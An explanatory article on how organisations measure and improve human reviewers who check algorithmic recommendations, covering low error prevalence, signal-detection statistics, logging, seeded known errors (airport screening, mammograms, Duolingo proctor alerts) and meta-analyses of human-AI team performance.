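| 25% | 1,500 | 375 | 80% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1% |

In an experiment where a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, these reviewers' doubts are usually right. When only 1% are wrong, the reviewers are just as skilled, but the job is discouraging because they reject far more correct recommendations than wrong ones. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day catches about one error every three days and rejects two or three correct recommendations every day. If a colleague points out each false rejection, the reviewer will learn to object less often.

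If these reviewers objected less often, they would miss more errors. Their discrimination (d′) is about 1.9. If that stayed the same, then for half their rejections to be right, they would have to raise their threshold until they caught only about 14 of the 100 errors.

Managers may also shorten or abolish review if they see how long it takes to catch each error and that 89% of rejections were mistaken. At two minutes a case, the 10,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about five and a half hours for each error caught, compared with 13 minutes when a quarter of recommendations are wrong. If there are two possible answers and every rejection is final, review also lowers accuracy from 99% to about 94.7%. It is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 8.25 times as much harm as a false rejection (495 false rejections divided by 60 errors caught), before counting the reviewers' time.

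Still, a rejected recommendation is about 25 times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one (11% compared with 0.4%). The organisation can therefore ask a colleague to check each rejection, which would be necessary in fewer than 6% of cases. If the colleague upheld 90% of the right rejections and 10% of the wrong ones, the organisation would catch 54 errors and lose only about 50 correct recommendations. Managers can also tell reviewers in advance that most rejections will turn out to be mistaken, and judge them by their detection and false rejection rates rather than by how often their rejections are right.

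### What to record

To calculate those rates, the software has to store the algorithm's recommendation, the reviewer's answer and the final decision separately, along with the time spent on the case. The reviewer's answer and the final decision can differ when a colleague or a policy overrides the reviewer. If the reviewer answers before seeing the recommendation, the software should also keep that first answer.

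A single "accept" or "reject" button can also mix two judgements. In the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Lee (2026), a software engineer at the language-learning company Duolingo, gives the example of a detector that flags headphones during an online exam. The proctor reviewing the recording sees that the object is a hearing aid and dismisses the flag. Recording this as a detection error would train the detector wrongly, because the object does look like headphones. Lee suggests asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether the exam-taker broke a rule. She also warns against logging only the click, since a user may accept an output and then rewrite or delete it.

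If reviewers accept recommendations faster every month, they may have stopped checking them. This is only a weak early warning, because they may instead have become more skilled.

An organisation can't use the log to find errors that everybody missed. It can have specialists recheck a random sample of accepted cases, but in the example above, only about four in 1,000 accepted recommendations are wrong, so estimating the detection rate this way would take a large and expensive sample. This is the main reason to plant errors for which the correct answers are already known.

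### Known errors in real work

Airports have tested security screeners with fictitious threats for years. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, which many countries require in airline baggage screening. The software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the software immediately identifies it as fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

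A screener who finds a fictitious gun in the image of a traveller's bag must look at the image again without the gun, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

Seeding is riskier when the wrong recommendation concerns a real person. If an insurer's software changes "pay" to "refuse" on a live claim and the reviewer misses it, the claimant could lose the money. The safest method is to replay a closed case under a fictitious name and block its result from taking effect. Evans and colleagues did this with their mammograms, giving each one an invented name and number and keeping the readings out of official reports. They told a radiologist about a test case only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. The radiologists had consented to the study, and none reported recognising a planted case during daily work. An organisation also has to keep seeded cases out of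 its business statistics and any data it uses to retrain the algorithm.

### Fabricated cheating alerts at Duolingo

Lee's talk also describes *When Machines Mislead*, a 2025 study of the Duolingo English Test, an online exam used in university admissions and visa decisions. One detector looks for typing patterns that suggest a test taker is copying text rather than composing it. When it raises an alert, a proctor examines the recording and decides whether the test taker cheated.

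The researchers took past sessions in which nobody had cheated, added fabricated alerts at particular moments, and gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors' decisions did not affect any exam results. They upheld half of the fabricated alerts, although they regularly scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks. Those checks apparently did not measure how proctors perform when the AI is wrong.

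The company then changed its guidelines. They now stated that an alert was only preliminary and that the proctor made the decision, and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. The rejection rates below are from the talk, and d′ and c follow from them:

| Guidelines | Fabricated alerts rejected | Genuine alerts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
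| Original | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Revised | 71% | 13% | 1.68 | 0.29 |

The proctors became more willing to reject alerts, whether genuine or fabricated, and may also have become better at telling the two apart. Requiring independent evidence could plausibly help them do so, since they will find some in a genuine case but should find none in a fabricated one.

Whether the new guidelines improve accuracy depends on the share of alerts that are false. Under them, 21 more of every 100 honest people with a false alert avoid an accusation, but four more of every 100 cheats go undetected. If both mistakes are equally bad, the change is worthwhile when more than 16% of alerts are false. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed cheat, that threshold falls to about 2%.

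However, the researchers tested the two sets of guidelines one after the other, so something else could have changed in between. An organisation can avoid this problem by randomly assigning reviewers to the old or new guidelines over the same few weeks, with the same mix of seeded errors. The seeded alerts may also have been easier to reject than real false alarms, which involve honest people who type in a suspicious way. The detector had not flagged any of the seeded sessions by itself.

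### What 44 out of 50 shows

Suppose the insurer seeds 50 wrong recommendations during a quarter and its reviewers catch 44, a detection rate of 88%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, is about 76% to 94%. If the algorithm also made 100 real errors that were similarly hard to detect, the reviewers would have missed about 12 of them, but plausibly as few as six or as many as 24.

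The result is good evidence that these reviewers catch most errors of the seeded kinds. It does not measure false rejections, so the insurer needs to report the false rejection rate from the same period alongside it.

Fifty errors are also too few for some obvious uses of the figure:

- **Judging one person.** A reviewer who saw ten of the errors and caught six has an interval of about 31% to 83%, which is too wide to justify remedial training.
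- **Spotting a decline.** If the team catches 40 out of 50 in the next quarter, the rate has fallen by eight percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about seven.
- **Reporting a precise rate.** Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 160 seeded errors, and more if the same few people judged them all.

A larger number of seeded errors would not help if they were easier to catch than the real ones. People who invent errors tend to choose clearly wrong ones, and the experts in *EduPanel* caught far more large errors than small ones. If the reviewers caught 88% of the seeded errors but only 60% of the real ones, 40 of the 100 real errors would get through, rather than the 12 implied by the seeded errors.

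Rechecking accepted cases could expose that gap, but slowly. In a random sample of 1,000 from the 10,000-case example, the insurer would expect to find about one missed error if the detection rate were 88% and about four if it were 60%. One sample is too small to distinguish these rates reliably, so the insurer would have to combine samples from several quarters. It can reduce the problem from the start by copying real errors that reviewers missed, including those found through complaints and appeals.

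### Seeded errors as a remedy

Seeding can also help people find more targets. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing in "probe" trials that always contained a target, and showing students where it was after they answered, raised detection on the ordinary trials. In one experiment, 32 students searching for two possible targets found 75.6% of the rare targets with probes and 68.0% without.

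Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms and concluded that probes improved discrimination, but false alarms were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to detect. If the false alarm rate was 1% without probes, a lower threshold for reporting a target could by itself have produced the same gain in detection while raising that rate only to about 1.8%. Eye-tracking gives their conclusion some independent support. With probes, students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the probes, and they more often looked at the target at least once.

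The same habit limits the benefit. When every probe contained the same one of the two targets, students became no better at finding the other. An insurer that seeds only misapplied exclusions should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing overlooked receipts, and it could miss this problem because they score highly on the seeded errors. It should seed every kind of error it knows of and add new kinds as they appear.

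These experiments also used a high proportion of probes. In the first, one trial in six was a probe, which is equivalent to adding 2,000 seeded cases to 10,000 real ones. The effect seems to come from making targets feel more common, so 50 seeded errors a quarter may be enough to measure detection but too few to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives another reason for caution, since it found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

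### Telling a worse algorithm from tired reviewers

Each reviewer sees too few errors to notice a change, so someone else has to watch the combined figures. If the algorithm's error rate doubled from 1% to 2% in the example above, rejections per 10,000 cases would rise from 555 to 610. That increase is about 2.4 times the variation expected by chance, so a central team might notice it. Errors confirmed by a second look would rise from 60 to 120, which is a much clearer signal.

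Confirmed errors can still mislead if reviewers change at the same time. Seeded errors reveal the difference:

| What has changed | Confirmed errors per 10,000 cases | Detection rate on seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60% |
| The algorithm makes twice as many errors | 120 | 60% |
| Reviewers catch half as many of the errors | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 60 | 30% |

In the last row, the number of confirmed errors looks normal, although reviewers now miss 140 errors instead of 40. The table assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to catch. If the algorithm starts making a new kind of mistake, reviewers may miss it while still scoring 60% on the old kinds, so the central team also needs the random checks of accepted cases.

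### What to expect from people and AI together

A well-run review step may still produce less accurate decisions than the algorithm alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

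The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, which raised the possibility that the problem was fading.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found little sign of that when they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage of the automated process, so extraction errors are possible.

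The comparison with "the better of the two" is also a little harsh. Chance affects both scores in any experiment, and the higher one is more likely to have been inflated by it. This matters most when people and AI are about equally good, so it is unlikely to explain the losses where the AI was much better.

These averages measure overall performance, so they don't show how many errors reviewers catch. The 10,000-case example would count as a failure by this measure because accuracy falls from 99% to 94.7%, even though the reviewers stop 60 errors. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the evidence on routing, but they did not establish that dividing the work caused the difference.

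The 2024 review also provides little evidence about experienced reviewers. Berger and colleagues reanalysed its mostly short experiments and found that only three of the studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. An insurer whose reviewers have worked with the same algorithm for a year can learn more about such changes from its own logs, if it has planted errors and kept the results from the start.
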